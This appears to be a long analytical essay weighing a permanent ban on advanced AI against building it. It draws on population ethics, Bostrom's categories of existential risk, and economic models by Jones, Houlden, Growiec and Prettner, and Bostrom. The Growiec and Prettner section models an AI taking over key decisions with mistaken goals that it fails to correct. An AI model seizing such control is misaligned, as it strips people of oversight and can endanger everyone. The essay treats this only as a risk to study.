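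If Thorstad is right, the argument against stagnation also weakens. When growth cannot make the world safe, a growing civilization and a stagnant one will both suffer a catastrophe eventually, though one may last longer than the other. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that faster growth can then shorten civilization's expected life. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the other values in their simulation stay the same. The growing society's hazard settles at about 0.5 per cent a year, so it lasts 200 years on average, compared with 1,000 for a society whose hazard stays at today's 0.1 per cent.

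In the 2019 discussion, Benjamin Todd similarly asked whether a civilization that is bound to end might still have tens of millions of years left, and suggested that extending that time could be very valuable. Aschenbrenner answered that worlds where humanity survives for a very long time matter far more than any world where a catastrophe is inevitable, though he wanted to think more about Todd's cases.

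### Who decides how much safety to buy

The Kuznets curve assumes that a single planner chooses safety policy for the whole world. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, said of the early draft that this "is assuming away approximately all of the problem", as quoted in the same 2019 discussion. He argued that under such a planner, the world would have learned enough from the SARS outbreak to stop COVID-19, and nobody would have nuclear arsenals, because the best amount to spend on detonating bombs is zero.

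Each country bears only part of the harm from a global catastrophe, and each politician thinks mainly about the next few years. Governments build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and rich countries can fear it as much as poor ones. Shulman therefore sees no reason to expect wealth alone to make the world safe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) acknowledge that their result assumes the best possible policy and may weaken or even reverse without it. They also cite more recent work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, even by conventional economic standards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing technology lowers total risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of greater wealth. A critic does have to show this, and nearly eighty years of nuclear rivalry between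 countries that kept getting richer suggest that a failure on this scale is possible.

Reviewers who examined the early draft in detail, in consultation with Trammell, thought it should change people's minds only a little about most of its claims. They found that equally reasonable assumptions about the hazard could easily lead to different conclusions. They were more confident that richer people care more about preserving their future relative to consuming more now, and that the best level of spending on safety therefore rises with wealth. Shulman asked whether governments would actually spend that much.

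Shulman's criticism doesn't affect the calculation of survival odds under a constant hazard, because that calculation doesn't involve a planner. But it suggests that a plateau could become safer without growth. If rivalry between countries keeps the danger high, disarmament and better treaties would lower it at any level of technology, and dismantling a warhead requires people to give up little consumption. A world that had kept a global ban on advanced AI for generations would already have inspectors and some means of punishing violations, which it could also use against other dangers.

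If the hazard were a hundred times lower than Stern's figure, such a world would last about 100,000 years on average. Permanent survival would require the hazard to keep falling forever, and natural disasters would remain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave out the possibility that better technology could prevent natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, and note that including it would strengthen their case for growth.

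### Extinction from another cause

If a ban on advanced AI were likely to end at some point, the world would only have to survive until then. If the ban had a 5 per cent chance of ending in every 30-year period, and the risk of a catastrophe were 0.1 per cent a year, there would be about a 37 per cent chance of a catastrophe before the ban ended. With a risk of 0.01 per cent a year, the chance would be about 6 per cent. These are large risks, though some people think the risk from building advanced AI soon is larger.

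The worst case for a world that gives up advanced AI to be safe is therefore that a war or a pandemic kills everyone, rather than that the world stays on a comfortable plateau. Such an extinction could happen in the first decade of a ban or in the thousandth year, even if society was still advancing slowly. This matters especially to anyone who follows maximin, because even a hazard of one in 870,000 makes extinction a possible outcome of forgoing AI as well as of building it.

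## How bad a permanent plateau would be for the long-run future

Longtermists who fear stagnation would call a permanent plateau a catastrophe even if civilization survived for a very long time without advanced AI. They compare that future with what a more capable civilization could have achieved, and by that standard 100,000 comfortable years on Earth amount to almost nothing. Other people don't see those years as a tragedy.

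### Whether a comfortable plateau is an existential catastrophe

Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, divides the risks of existential catastrophe into four classes:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
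- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, then permanently ruins them.

Bostrom divides permanent stagnation into three subtypes. In an unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its wealth and technology and never gets them back. In a recurrent collapse, it keeps rebuilding and collapsing again. In plateauing, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below technological maturity. A world that never built advanced AI and never reached maturity by other means would be plateauing, so it would count as an existential catastrophe in his scheme even if everyone in it lived well.

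Calling a permanent plateau an existential catastrophe does not show that it would be terrible. Bostrom says that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, though he expects most of them would be. He also assumes, for simplicity, that lives are usually good, that their value adds up, and that a life counts the same whether or not the person already exists. Someone who rejects the last assumption can accept his categories and still not mind a plateau.

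In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes into extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilization and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization is intact "but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". A comfortable plateau does not fit any of these easily. People and civilization would survive, and nobody living through it would call it terrible. Its value would be small only in comparison with what civilization might otherwise have achieved.

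Ord defines an existential catastrophe in terms of the loss of humanity's potential, so whether a plateau counts as one depends on what "potential" means. Greaves (2023) considers several meanings in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. If potential is the value of the best future that remains possible, a plateau may destroy none of it, because people could still change their minds and build advanced AI. Greaves rejects this meaning. She imagines a worldwide dictatorship with only a 1 per cent chance of ever falling, and thinks its arrival should count as an existential catastrophe even though the best future would still be possible.

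Potential could also mean how well the future would go if humanity acted as well as it could. A plateau that people maintained by choice would again leave potential intact. Greaves rejects this meaning too, because a permanent dictatorship would also leave potential intact, since there would be no dictatorship if everyone acted well.

She prefers to count an event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, which is the probability-weighted average of the value of each possible future. She suggests a threshold of 90 per cent but says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of a very good future with mature technology, and that nearly all the expected value comes from it. A ban on advanced AI would then be an existential catastrophe if it cut that chance below 4 per cent, or below 20 per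 cent using the 50 per cent threshold. A ban that later generations would probably lift, while they could still build the technology, might not count as an existential catastrophe under either threshold.

A plateau could also arrive without any clear event. Greaves notes that one could see the settlement of space as an enormous gain without seeing a failure ever to settle it as a catastrophe, because a failure to do something is not an event. A slow fall in the birth rate, for example, is much harder to date than the signing of a permanent treaty. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* notes that, in Ord's treatment of climate change, the catastrophe could happen when people lock in a disaster, long before the disaster itself. By the same reasoning, the catastrophe of permanent stagnation could happen when the stagnation is locked in, even if nobody notices anything unusual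 at the time.

### A billionth of the possible future

Some longtermists consider stagnation about as bad as extinction because either would lose nearly all of the future's possible value. They assign a value of zero to a future in which AI destroys humanity this century, and perhaps a billionth of the best possible value to one in which humanity gives up advanced AI and survives for 100,000 years at about today's level of welfare.

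In absolute terms, the same plateau could still contain many lives that extinction would prevent. With 8 billion people alive at any time, each living for 80 years, 100,000 years would contain about 10 trillion lives, more than 80 times the number of people who have ever lived.

Both descriptions are correct. A person who hoped for a trillion dollars and gets $1,000, a billionth of that, has lost nearly as much as someone who gets nothing, but still has $1,000.

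The billionth is only an illustration. The share depends on how large the future could otherwise be, and Bostrom's figures for that vary enormously. The table compares them with a plateau of 10 trillion (10^13) lives, assuming all lives are equally good.

| What the future could otherwise contain | Lives | Share that the plateau achieves |
|---|---|---|
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10^16 | One thousandth |
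| The future implied by the longtermists' comparison | 10^22 | One billionth |
| Biological humans on planets throughout the reachable universe | 10^32 | 10^−19 |
| Minds running on computers throughout the reachable universe | 10^52 | 10^−39 |

The third row assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. The last row assumes that computers could run conscious minds and that future civilizations could power them very efficiently with starlight. Bostrom calls both figures lower bounds, but nobody knows whether either assumption holds. The plateau is the same in every row and looks worse only because the imagined alternative is larger.

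The estimate in the first row requires no space travel or digital minds. A population of one billion that stayed at today's level of technology for a billion years would reach all 10^16 lives, so the plateau falls short because it ends too soon, not because technology stops. Better technology would still matter for survival and quality of life, but it would not be needed to support a larger population.

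Suppose the only options are a permanent plateau, worth a billionth of the best future on the proportional scale, and building advanced AI, which leads either to the best future or to extinction. Anyone who wants to maximize expected total welfare should build AI as long as its chance of success is above one in a billion. They should choose it over the plateau even if the chance of extinction were 99.9 per cent. Many people would take this as a reason to doubt the method rather than to build AI.

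However, those options leave out waiting. Bostrom describes a delay of even several million years as "brief" compared with the time available to a mature civilization. If the best future lasts a billion years and each year is worth the same, a delay of 1,000 years loses one millionth of its value. If researchers used the time to raise the chance of success by one percentage point, the gain would be about 10,000 times the loss. The risk of a war or pandemic during the delay could still outweigh this gain. Someone who cares about the long-run future for Bostrom's reasons therefore has reason to fear a permanent ban but very little reason to mind a long temporary one, provided civilization survives it and can still build the technology afterwards.

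### Four ways of valuing future lives

The comparison so far has added up the value of every life. Philosophers disagree about whether that is the right way to compare futures with different numbers of people in them, a subject known as population ethics. Four views are enough to show how much the verdict on a plateau can change:

- On the total view, a future is better the more welfare it contains, adding together everyone who ever lives.
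- On the average view, it is better the higher the welfare of the average person.
- On a critical-level view, an additional life improves the world only if its welfare is above some fixed level.
- On a person-affecting view, the fact that someone would have a good life is no reason to create them.

We can illustrate how the first three views work with invented scores, where a life as good as today's average scores 1. We assume that the 120 billion people born so far averaged 0.3 and that the best future would contain 10^22 lives, each scoring 2.

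| View | Extinction | Plateau | Best future | How far the plateau gets from extinction to the best future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 10^13 | 2 × 10^22 | One two-billionth |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.99 | 2 | 41% |
| Critical level of 0.5 | 0 | 5 × 10^12 | 1.5 × 10^22 | One three-billionth |
| Critical level of 1.2 | 0 | −2 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^21 | Worse than extinction |

The total and critical-level rows count only future lives. The average includes past lives too.

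On the total view, the plateau is nearly as bad as extinction when measured as a share of what was possible. Critics object that this view lets the number of people outweigh their quality of life too easily. In *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, Rupert Read, a British environmental philosopher, and a co-author describe a world of 100 people, each with a happiness of 100. Doubling everyone's happiness would raise the total to 20,000, but adding 20,000 people with a happiness of 1 would raise it to 30,000. They think most people would immediately see that adding these lives, which are barely worth living, does not make the world better.

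On the average view, the number of future people hardly matters. The plateau falls well short of the best future in the table only because lives in the best future are twice as good. If those lives were only as good as today's, the plateau would be about 99 per cent of the way from extinction to the best future in value, however many galaxies people had settled. On this view, the case against stagnation therefore depends on how much technology could improve a life, for instance by curing diseases or slowing ageing.

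The philosopher Derek Parfit objected that the average view counts past lives, so whether it would be good for humanity to continue could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. The economist John Quiggin defends a narrower version in the comments on Schliesser's (2023) essay *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*. He treats average welfare as a guide to public policy for the people who actually exist in a society, not as a way to judge the goodness of the universe. Another commenter, Matt, is sympathetic but replies that this sets aside the question philosophers like Parfit were trying to answer. Quiggin's version is useful to a government choosing a pension system, but less useful for a decision that determines whether there will be any future people.

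A critical-level view avoids the conclusion that enough barely good lives can outweigh anything, but a plateau can look even worse on it than on the total view. If today's average life falls below the critical level, every generation on the plateau makes the world worse, and extinction now would be better than 100,000 more years like these. With a critical level of exactly 1, the plateau would be worth nothing. Defenders can avoid this by setting the level lower, but they would still have to explain why a life that is good for the person living it should ever make the world worse.

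The person-affecting view separates the two outcomes most clearly. Extinction by AI would kill 8 billion people, whereas a plateau would only leave some possible people uncreated. On this view, giving up advanced AI would mainly harm people already alive. Ord sometimes reasoned in a similar way when he was younger, according to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books. He supposed that the destruction of humanity might not be bad at all, because people who never exist cannot suffer, but he later came to see it as one of the worst things that could happen.

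A common version of the view adds that people have a reason not to create miserable lives. If 1 per cent of the lives on the plateau were not worth living, that would be 100 billion lives, and the good lives would not offset them, because on this view the fact that a life would be good is no reason to create it. Followers of this version might therefore regret the plateau even though they see no loss in leaving the galaxies unsettled.

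Some things may be valuable for reasons other than welfare. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks people owe loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project. That project includes the search for knowledge, the arts, the hope of a more just society, and each generation's interest in the lives of its children. Extinction would end all of it, while a plateau would slow or end the scientific part and leave the rest largely intact. On Adams's view, a plateau therefore seems to be a serious loss, but a much smaller one than extinction.

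Most ethical theories give people some reason to prevent extinction, if only because it would kill everyone alive. Far fewer imply that a comfortable plateau would be a comparable loss. Some people in the effective altruism movement have therefore proposed discussing the two risks separately instead of calling both existential.

### People who would welcome an end to growth

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of an economy that no longer grows. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he wrote that the "stationary state", in which capital and population stop increasing, would on the whole be a considerable improvement on the society he lived in, though earlier economists had dreaded it. He argued that richer countries already produced enough and mainly needed to distribute it better, and that people would be better off when nobody was poor and nobody wanted to be richer. He also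 saw little reason to want a larger population, even if the world could feed one, because people need solitude and contact with nature.

Mill's stationary state still includes technological progress. He expected the arts, education and morals to keep improving, probably faster once people were no longer preoccupied with getting ahead. He also expected industrial inventions to continue, and thought they would finally shorten the working day instead of just increasing wealth. In the terms used here, A would keep rising while people took the benefit as leisure. Mill's argument therefore counts against the idea that a fixed population and a fixed amount of wealth must be a disaster, but it doesn't support doing without better technology.

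Read and his co-author object to the word "stagnation". In *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, they accuse MacAskill of applying it to any society without economic growth in order to make the alternatives sound bad. They say a steady state is a dynamic equilibrium in which many things keep changing. They cite societies that abolished slavery or gave up farming as examples of reflection, which they argue matters more than growth. They also think growth is destroying the natural systems people depend on, and they want societies to consider not building artificial general intelligence at all.

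The objection to the word "stagnation" is fair when it concerns output. An economy could stop increasing its yearly use of energy and materials while its medicine and politics kept improving, and calling that stagnant would be misleading. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that technology would stop improving, because people would still lack the treatments that researchers never found, whatever the situation was called.

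Read and his co-author also compare two imagined worlds. In World A, 20 billion people live at once, ruin the planet and leave no descendants. In World B, only a million people live in each generation, but humanity lasts for 300,000 years, for a total of 10 billion people. World A has twice as many people in total. The critics think World B is plainly better, and presume that MacAskill would have to choose World A.

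A longtermist can accept their judgment without accepting a plateau. The example presents a choice between more people and a longer future, but a civilization that could deflect asteroids and live on several planets might have more of both. If the goal is for humanity to last as long as possible, a society stuck on one planet with limited technology is a poor way to achieve it. World B is a strong objection to valuing only the number of people, but it gives little reason to oppose technological progress. The critics would answer that pursuing such technology is what endangers humanity, which is a disagreement about facts as much as values.

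Schliesser complains that MacAskill relies too heavily on population ethics. People can want civilization to survive for other reasons, and Schliesser mentions lasting peace, an end to hunger, more leisure, and the arts and sciences. A stagnant world could achieve several of these. The world already grows enough food for everyone, for example, so ending hunger would depend mostly on politics and income. Schliesser also objects that calculations about the far future have no solid basis, and cites the economist Itai Sher's remark that MacAskill's book makes "too many heroic assumptions". The gap between 10^16 and 10^52 possible lives gives this objection some weight.

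MacAskill himself expects growth to end eventually, because the number of atoms within reach is limited. In an earlier essay, Schliesser says he does not see why people could not keep getting more value from each atom. If they could, a civilization confined to one planet might keep improving for a very long time. Otherwise, even the most ambitious longtermist future ends in a plateau, and the dispute with Mill is about how high that plateau should be.

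The main longtermist reply is that these critics show that a plateau could be good, but not that nothing much better was available. Bostrom says that disease, poverty, injustice and biological limits often spoil lives today, and that even lives on Earth could become considerably better. If technology had stopped advancing for good in 1848, English people might still have built a fairer society and worked shorter hours, but about a quarter of their children would have gone on dying before the age of five. People living on that plateau could have found it acceptable because they would not have known how much better life could be.

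This reply is strongest for medicine, where everyone can recognize the loss, and weaker for the galaxies. Bostrom attributes the possible improvement to both moral and technological progress, and a plateau rules out only the technological part. It is also controversial whether a person who never exists loses anything, as a child who dies of measles does. Forgoing better medicine is not by itself a loss comparable with extinction, so a longtermist still has to count the people a larger civilization would have created.

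### Outcomes worse than extinction

A plateau could also be miserable. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a stable worldwide regime blocks new technology. Surveillance and drugs that act on the brain might make it impossible to overthrow. If lives under such a regime were as bad as today's average life is good, 100,000 years of them would be as much worse than extinction as the comfortable plateau would be better than extinction. A collapse without recovery could produce the same result more slowly, if people had to live at subsistence level with no hope of anything else.

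A worldwide ban on advanced AI would need enforcement, which would slightly increase the risk of tyranny without making it inevitable. States already inspect nuclear plants without controlling what everyone does at home. Enforcement would become more intrusive if falling computer prices let small groups build dangerous systems, but prices would fall more slowly as technology levelled off. The risk would depend heavily on whether the ban's enforcers were accountable to anyone.

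The futures with advanced AI vary just as widely. Extinction by AI has a value of zero only if whatever replaces humanity has no value either. Greaves points out that if intelligent, sentient machines took over and flourished, the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. On the total view, if they achieved even a millionth of what was possible, their future would be a thousand times as valuable as the longtermists' plateau. Many people would find this no consolation for the deaths of 8 billion. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, machines that feel nothing replace conscious beings, leaving a rich future with arguably nobody in it to benefit.

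AI could also produce suffering on a scale that no earthbound society could match. Bostrom mentions "hellish" outcomes, worse than nonexistence, but does not explore them. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people to torture, then dies, after which life returns to normal. With enough victims, this would be as bad as human extinction, although it would neither end humanity nor permanently damage its prospects. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* treats suffering catastrophes as a separate category that partly overlaps with existential ones.

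A lack of advanced technology limits both the best and the worst that can happen. If the reachable universe could support 10^22 good lives, it could presumably support 10^22 terrible ones. On the total view, those terrible lives would be a billion times as bad as 100,000 years of worldwide tyranny on Earth. A permanent tyranny might also be harder to maintain without advanced AI. In one of Greaves's examples, AI allows a dictatorship to last forever while most people keep hoping to overthrow it.

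Even a mostly wonderful future in space could contain many miserable lives. If one in a thousand of 10^22 lives were miserable, that would be 10^19 lives, a million times the total number on the plateau. Someone who thinks preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness could therefore prefer the plateau. But the same person might prefer painless extinction to either, because even a comfortable plateau would contain 100,000 more years of illness and grief.

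## What people alive today would lose

People alive today will miss nearly everything a civilization might achieve over a billion years, whether or not anyone builds advanced AI. If no one does, their living standards will rise more slowly and most of them will die of ordinary causes within a few decades. An AI catastrophe would kill them much sooner. Several writers have tried to calculate how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth or longer lives.

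### Faster growth against a risk of extinction

Charles Jones, who described the Empty Planet, also modelled this choice in a 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, published in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*. He supposes that a society can run an advanced AI for T years. While the AI is on, consumption per person grows at a rate g, but each year there is a probability δ that the AI kills everyone. After T years, consumption per person has risen by a factor of e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). For simplicity, the model treats all the growth and risk as arriving at once, with no growth afterwards.

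Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by a fraction g, but it also puts everyone's life at risk with probability δ. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The extra year is worthwhile as long as δ × v is less than g, so the society should switch the AI off when

v = g/δ

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, based on a value of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6.

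If AI brings growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent a year, g/δ is 10. The society should then run the AI until people are rich enough for v to rise from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, v equals 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's, so consumption has to rise 55-fold. If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, so consumption has to rise by only 57 per cent.

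| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

At a risk of 2 per cent a year, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the society should never switch the AI on for any of these values of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures. They show how much the answer can change within the range of risks that experts consider possible.

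He also points out that poorer people would accept more risk, because extra consumption is worth more to them. With γ = 2, anyone who consumes less than about 86 per cent of the American average, which includes most of the world, would accept the 2 per cent risk. But the same formula implies that a person who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, about $5,700 a year, is no better off alive than dead. Billions of people live on less than that and would surely disagree, so the formula is a poor guide to how much risk they should accept.

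### Why longer lives justify more risk

In Jones's second model, consumption without AI grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. Building AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. If it goes well, consumption either grows by 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite at once, an extreme case Jones calls a singularity. In some versions AI also halves the death rate, so people live 200 years on average. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

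| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies very little risk, because well-being has an upper limit. With γ = 2, the average American is at 6 on a scale where death is 0 and infinite consumption is 7. Unlimited wealth could therefore improve each year of life by only a sixth, and ordinary growth would eventually bring much of that improvement.

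In Jones's model, each additional year of life is as good as the one before. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units", since both change how long people can expect to live.

Most of the 27 to 30 per cent comes from longer lives. Jones discounts future well-being by 1 per cent a year, after allowing for births. Adding the 1 per cent death rate gives 2 per cent, so a steady level of well-being is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years of it today. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 25 per cent chance of extinction would bring it back to 50, so longer lives alone justify a 25 per cent risk. Higher consumption adds only a few percentage points.

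Jones's planner also counts people born later, but the calculation is the same for someone who counts only people alive now and discounts their future by 1 per cent a year. Without discounting, doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent.

In these models, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is the same for an individual as the certain death of a random tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that this view would lower the acceptable risk.

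### Growth without AI

In Jones's first model, growth stops whenever the AI is off, which makes AI look better than it would if other research continued. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, let consumption grow by 2 per cent a year without AI and spread the risk over the years the AI runs. With γ close to 1, AI growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent a year, the optimal time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15, and in another case it fell to zero.

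The reason is easiest to see when γ is exactly 1. If consumption grows at g₀ without AI and people discount the future at a rate ρ, they should switch the AI off when

v = (g − g₀)/δ − g₀/ρ

Growth from other sources reduces the advantage of AI (the first term). It also makes survival more valuable (the second term), because people can look forward to getting richer anyway. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, v should rise only to 7.6, which takes 16 years. At 1 per cent, the right-hand side equals today's v of 6, so the AI should stay off.

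The effect is smaller if AI brings growth of 30 per cent, because 2 per cent is small by comparison. Houlden also considered a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from AI by 5 or 10 per cent of its initial level. The pause improved welfare only when γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger reduction. Houlden cautions against taking these results too literally.

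Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are more pessimistic about building AI. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and argue that growth would be explosive only if AI also took over the most important decisions, because human decision-makers would be too slow. They assume growth of 1.75 per cent a year without such a takeover, but with it growth could approach the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20 to 30 per cent a year.

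Extinction need not follow immediately in their model. An AI might start with good goals but fail to correct them as its actions had unexpected side effects. If p₁ is the probability that such AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong from the start and p₄ that it cannot correct them later, the probability of catastrophe is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Setting all four to 50 per cent gives about 19 per cent. Growiec and Prettner treat such numbers as illustrations and ask how much risk a planner acting for humanity should tolerate. If γ is above 1, which they consider realistic, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might prefer never to develop this kind of AI if nobody could eliminate it. The gains from growth can outweigh the risk of losing everything only when γ is 1 or less, which means well-being has no upper limit.

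With γ = 2, for instance, someone who consumes ten times the minimum needed to survive has 90 per cent of the highest possible well-being in Growiec and Prettner's model. Even unlimited consumption could add only a ninth to that. Growiec and Prettner also warn that the political leaders and company heads who decide whether to deploy AI may be much less averse to risk than the public. However, their basic welfare formula does not include longer individual lives, which made the largest difference to Jones's results.

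Reducing the risk is valuable even to someone who cares only about people alive today. Jones (2025) notes in a follow-up, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, that American policymakers value existing lives at about $10 million each. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person, more than annual output per person.

### If growth stopped tomorrow

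The case for AI should be stronger if giving it up means stagnation. The next table uses Jones's second model to compare annual growth of 2 per cent without AI to zero growth without AI. Growth with AI is 10 per cent in every case.

| γ | Acceptable risk if growth without AI is 2% | If it is zero | 2%, and AI halves the death rate | Zero, and AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 44% | 57% | 63% |
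| 2 | 5% | 12% | 29% | 34% |
| 3 | 2% | 7% | 27% | 30% |

When γ is 2 or 3 and AI does not lengthen lives, stagnation more than doubles the acceptable risk, which still remains quite low. If AI does lengthen lives, stagnation makes much less difference.

In the same model with γ = 2, people who expected 2 per cent growth and got none would lose about 8 per cent of the value of the rest of their lives, while extinction would take all of it. The 8 per cent figure uses Jones's death rate, which implies that people live another 100 years on average. With a more realistic 40 years, the loss from stagnation would be about 6 per cent, because people would miss fewer years of growth.

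Even this overstates how much people alive today would probably lose, since growth would not stop at once. If the number of researchers stayed constant and ideas got harder to find as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimate, output per person would still rise by almost 50 per cent over the next 40 years. It would rise by about 40 per cent if the number of researchers fell by 1 per cent a year. Slower growth would therefore harm existing people far less than an AI catastrophe would. Anyone who argues that their loss is comparable has to appeal to the longer and healthier lives that AI might make possible.

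### Everyone dies anyway

In his 2026 working paper on when to build superintelligence, Nick Bostrom responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. He replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a player who declines to play is safe.

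His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person has another 40 years to live. He also assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying is about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

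Suppose that building superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 97 per cent. Bostrom also considers a case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years. The condition is then (1 − x) × 60 > 40, so x must be below one third.

| Remaining life expectancy if all goes well | Highest risk that still raises life expectancy |
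|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% |
| 80 years | 50% |
| 200 years | 80% |
| 1,400 years | 97% |

Economic growth is not part of this calculation, but stagnation can still affect it by slowing medical progress. If ordinary research would have given people ten more years, forgoing AI would leave them with 50 years instead of 40. An AI that raised their remaining life expectancy to 60 years would then be worth a risk of only 17 per cent. If AI brought 1,400 years, the extra ten would barely change the acceptable risk.

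The 97 per cent figure also depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. If people discount future years at a rate ρ, a life with a yearly death rate m is worth 1/(m + ρ) years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, an ordinary life is worth about 18 years and the very long one about 33, so the acceptable risk falls to 44 per cent.

Each additional year of life might also be worth less to a person than the one before, as with additional consumption. Few people would take a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this with a γ of 0.26, taken from studies of how people value health. This γ applies to years of life, so it is not comparable with Jones's 2 or 3, which apply to consumption. By itself, it lowers the acceptable risk only from 97 to 93 per cent. With 3 per cent discounting as well, the acceptable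 risk falls to 35 per cent, or to 61 per cent if life with superintelligence were also twice as good.

### How long to wait

In practice, people could wait and make AI safer before building it. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall from an initial level p₀ at a continuous rate r while people go on dying at the ordinary rate m₀, which is 1/40 a year. If superintelligence succeeds, the death rate drops to m₁, or 1/1,400. The delay that gives people alive today the longest expected lives is

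t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

When the number in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best not to wait. The table applies his formula to several cases, without discounting.

| Initial risk | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 5 years |

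Long delays are unnecessary if safety research is very fast and hardly worthwhile if it is very slow. In one scenario, launching immediately is best even with a 50 per cent chance of extinction, because the risk would fall too slowly to make up for the people who would die during a delay.

Discounting lengthens the best delay because it reduces the value of the centuries a successful launch would bring. In the same cell, a discount rate of 3 per cent changes the best policy from launching immediately to waiting about 29 years. Giving less value to additional years also favours waiting. Discounting has the opposite effect if superintelligence would make life much better as well as longer, because impatient people want the improvement sooner.

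Giving priority to the worse off favours a shorter delay, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not live to benefit from a later, safer launch. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to anyone's life. An 80-year-old with nine years left would gain from a launch if the risk of death were below 69 per cent, but for a 20-year-old with 55 years left, the risk would have to be below 27 per cent.

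Bostrom considers an exception he calls the "full cup" view, on which years beyond about 70 add little to a life. This view would give more weight to the young, who have not yet had their 70 years, and would favour a longer wait. He rejects it, arguing that old age seems less worth having today largely because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might relieve. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

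His more detailed model assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. The best policy is then often to develop superintelligence quickly and pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A medical breakthrough that did not depend on superintelligence could justify a much longer wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime. Stagnation makes such a breakthrough less likely, which strengthens his case for building superintelligence soon.

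Bostrom also worries that a pause might push research into secret programmes or harden into a permanent ban, particularly under a strictly enforced international agreement. He says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. They leave out future generations and what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the possible moral status of digital minds.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

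The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that Bostrom can set policy aside so easily. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of arguing for a rush to superintelligence while leaving himself room to say he only worked out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to study first, and he fears policymakers will take the results literally.

Bostrom told other critics that he does not claim the view is correct. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated ethics, and that philosophers can learn by studying each part separately. He also pointed out that some of his earlier papers mostly took an impersonal perspective, which counts everyone who might ever live as well as people alive today. That perspective, he said, is even further from how governments make decisions. His critics answered that people can care less about future generations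 than about themselves without being indifferent to human extinction.

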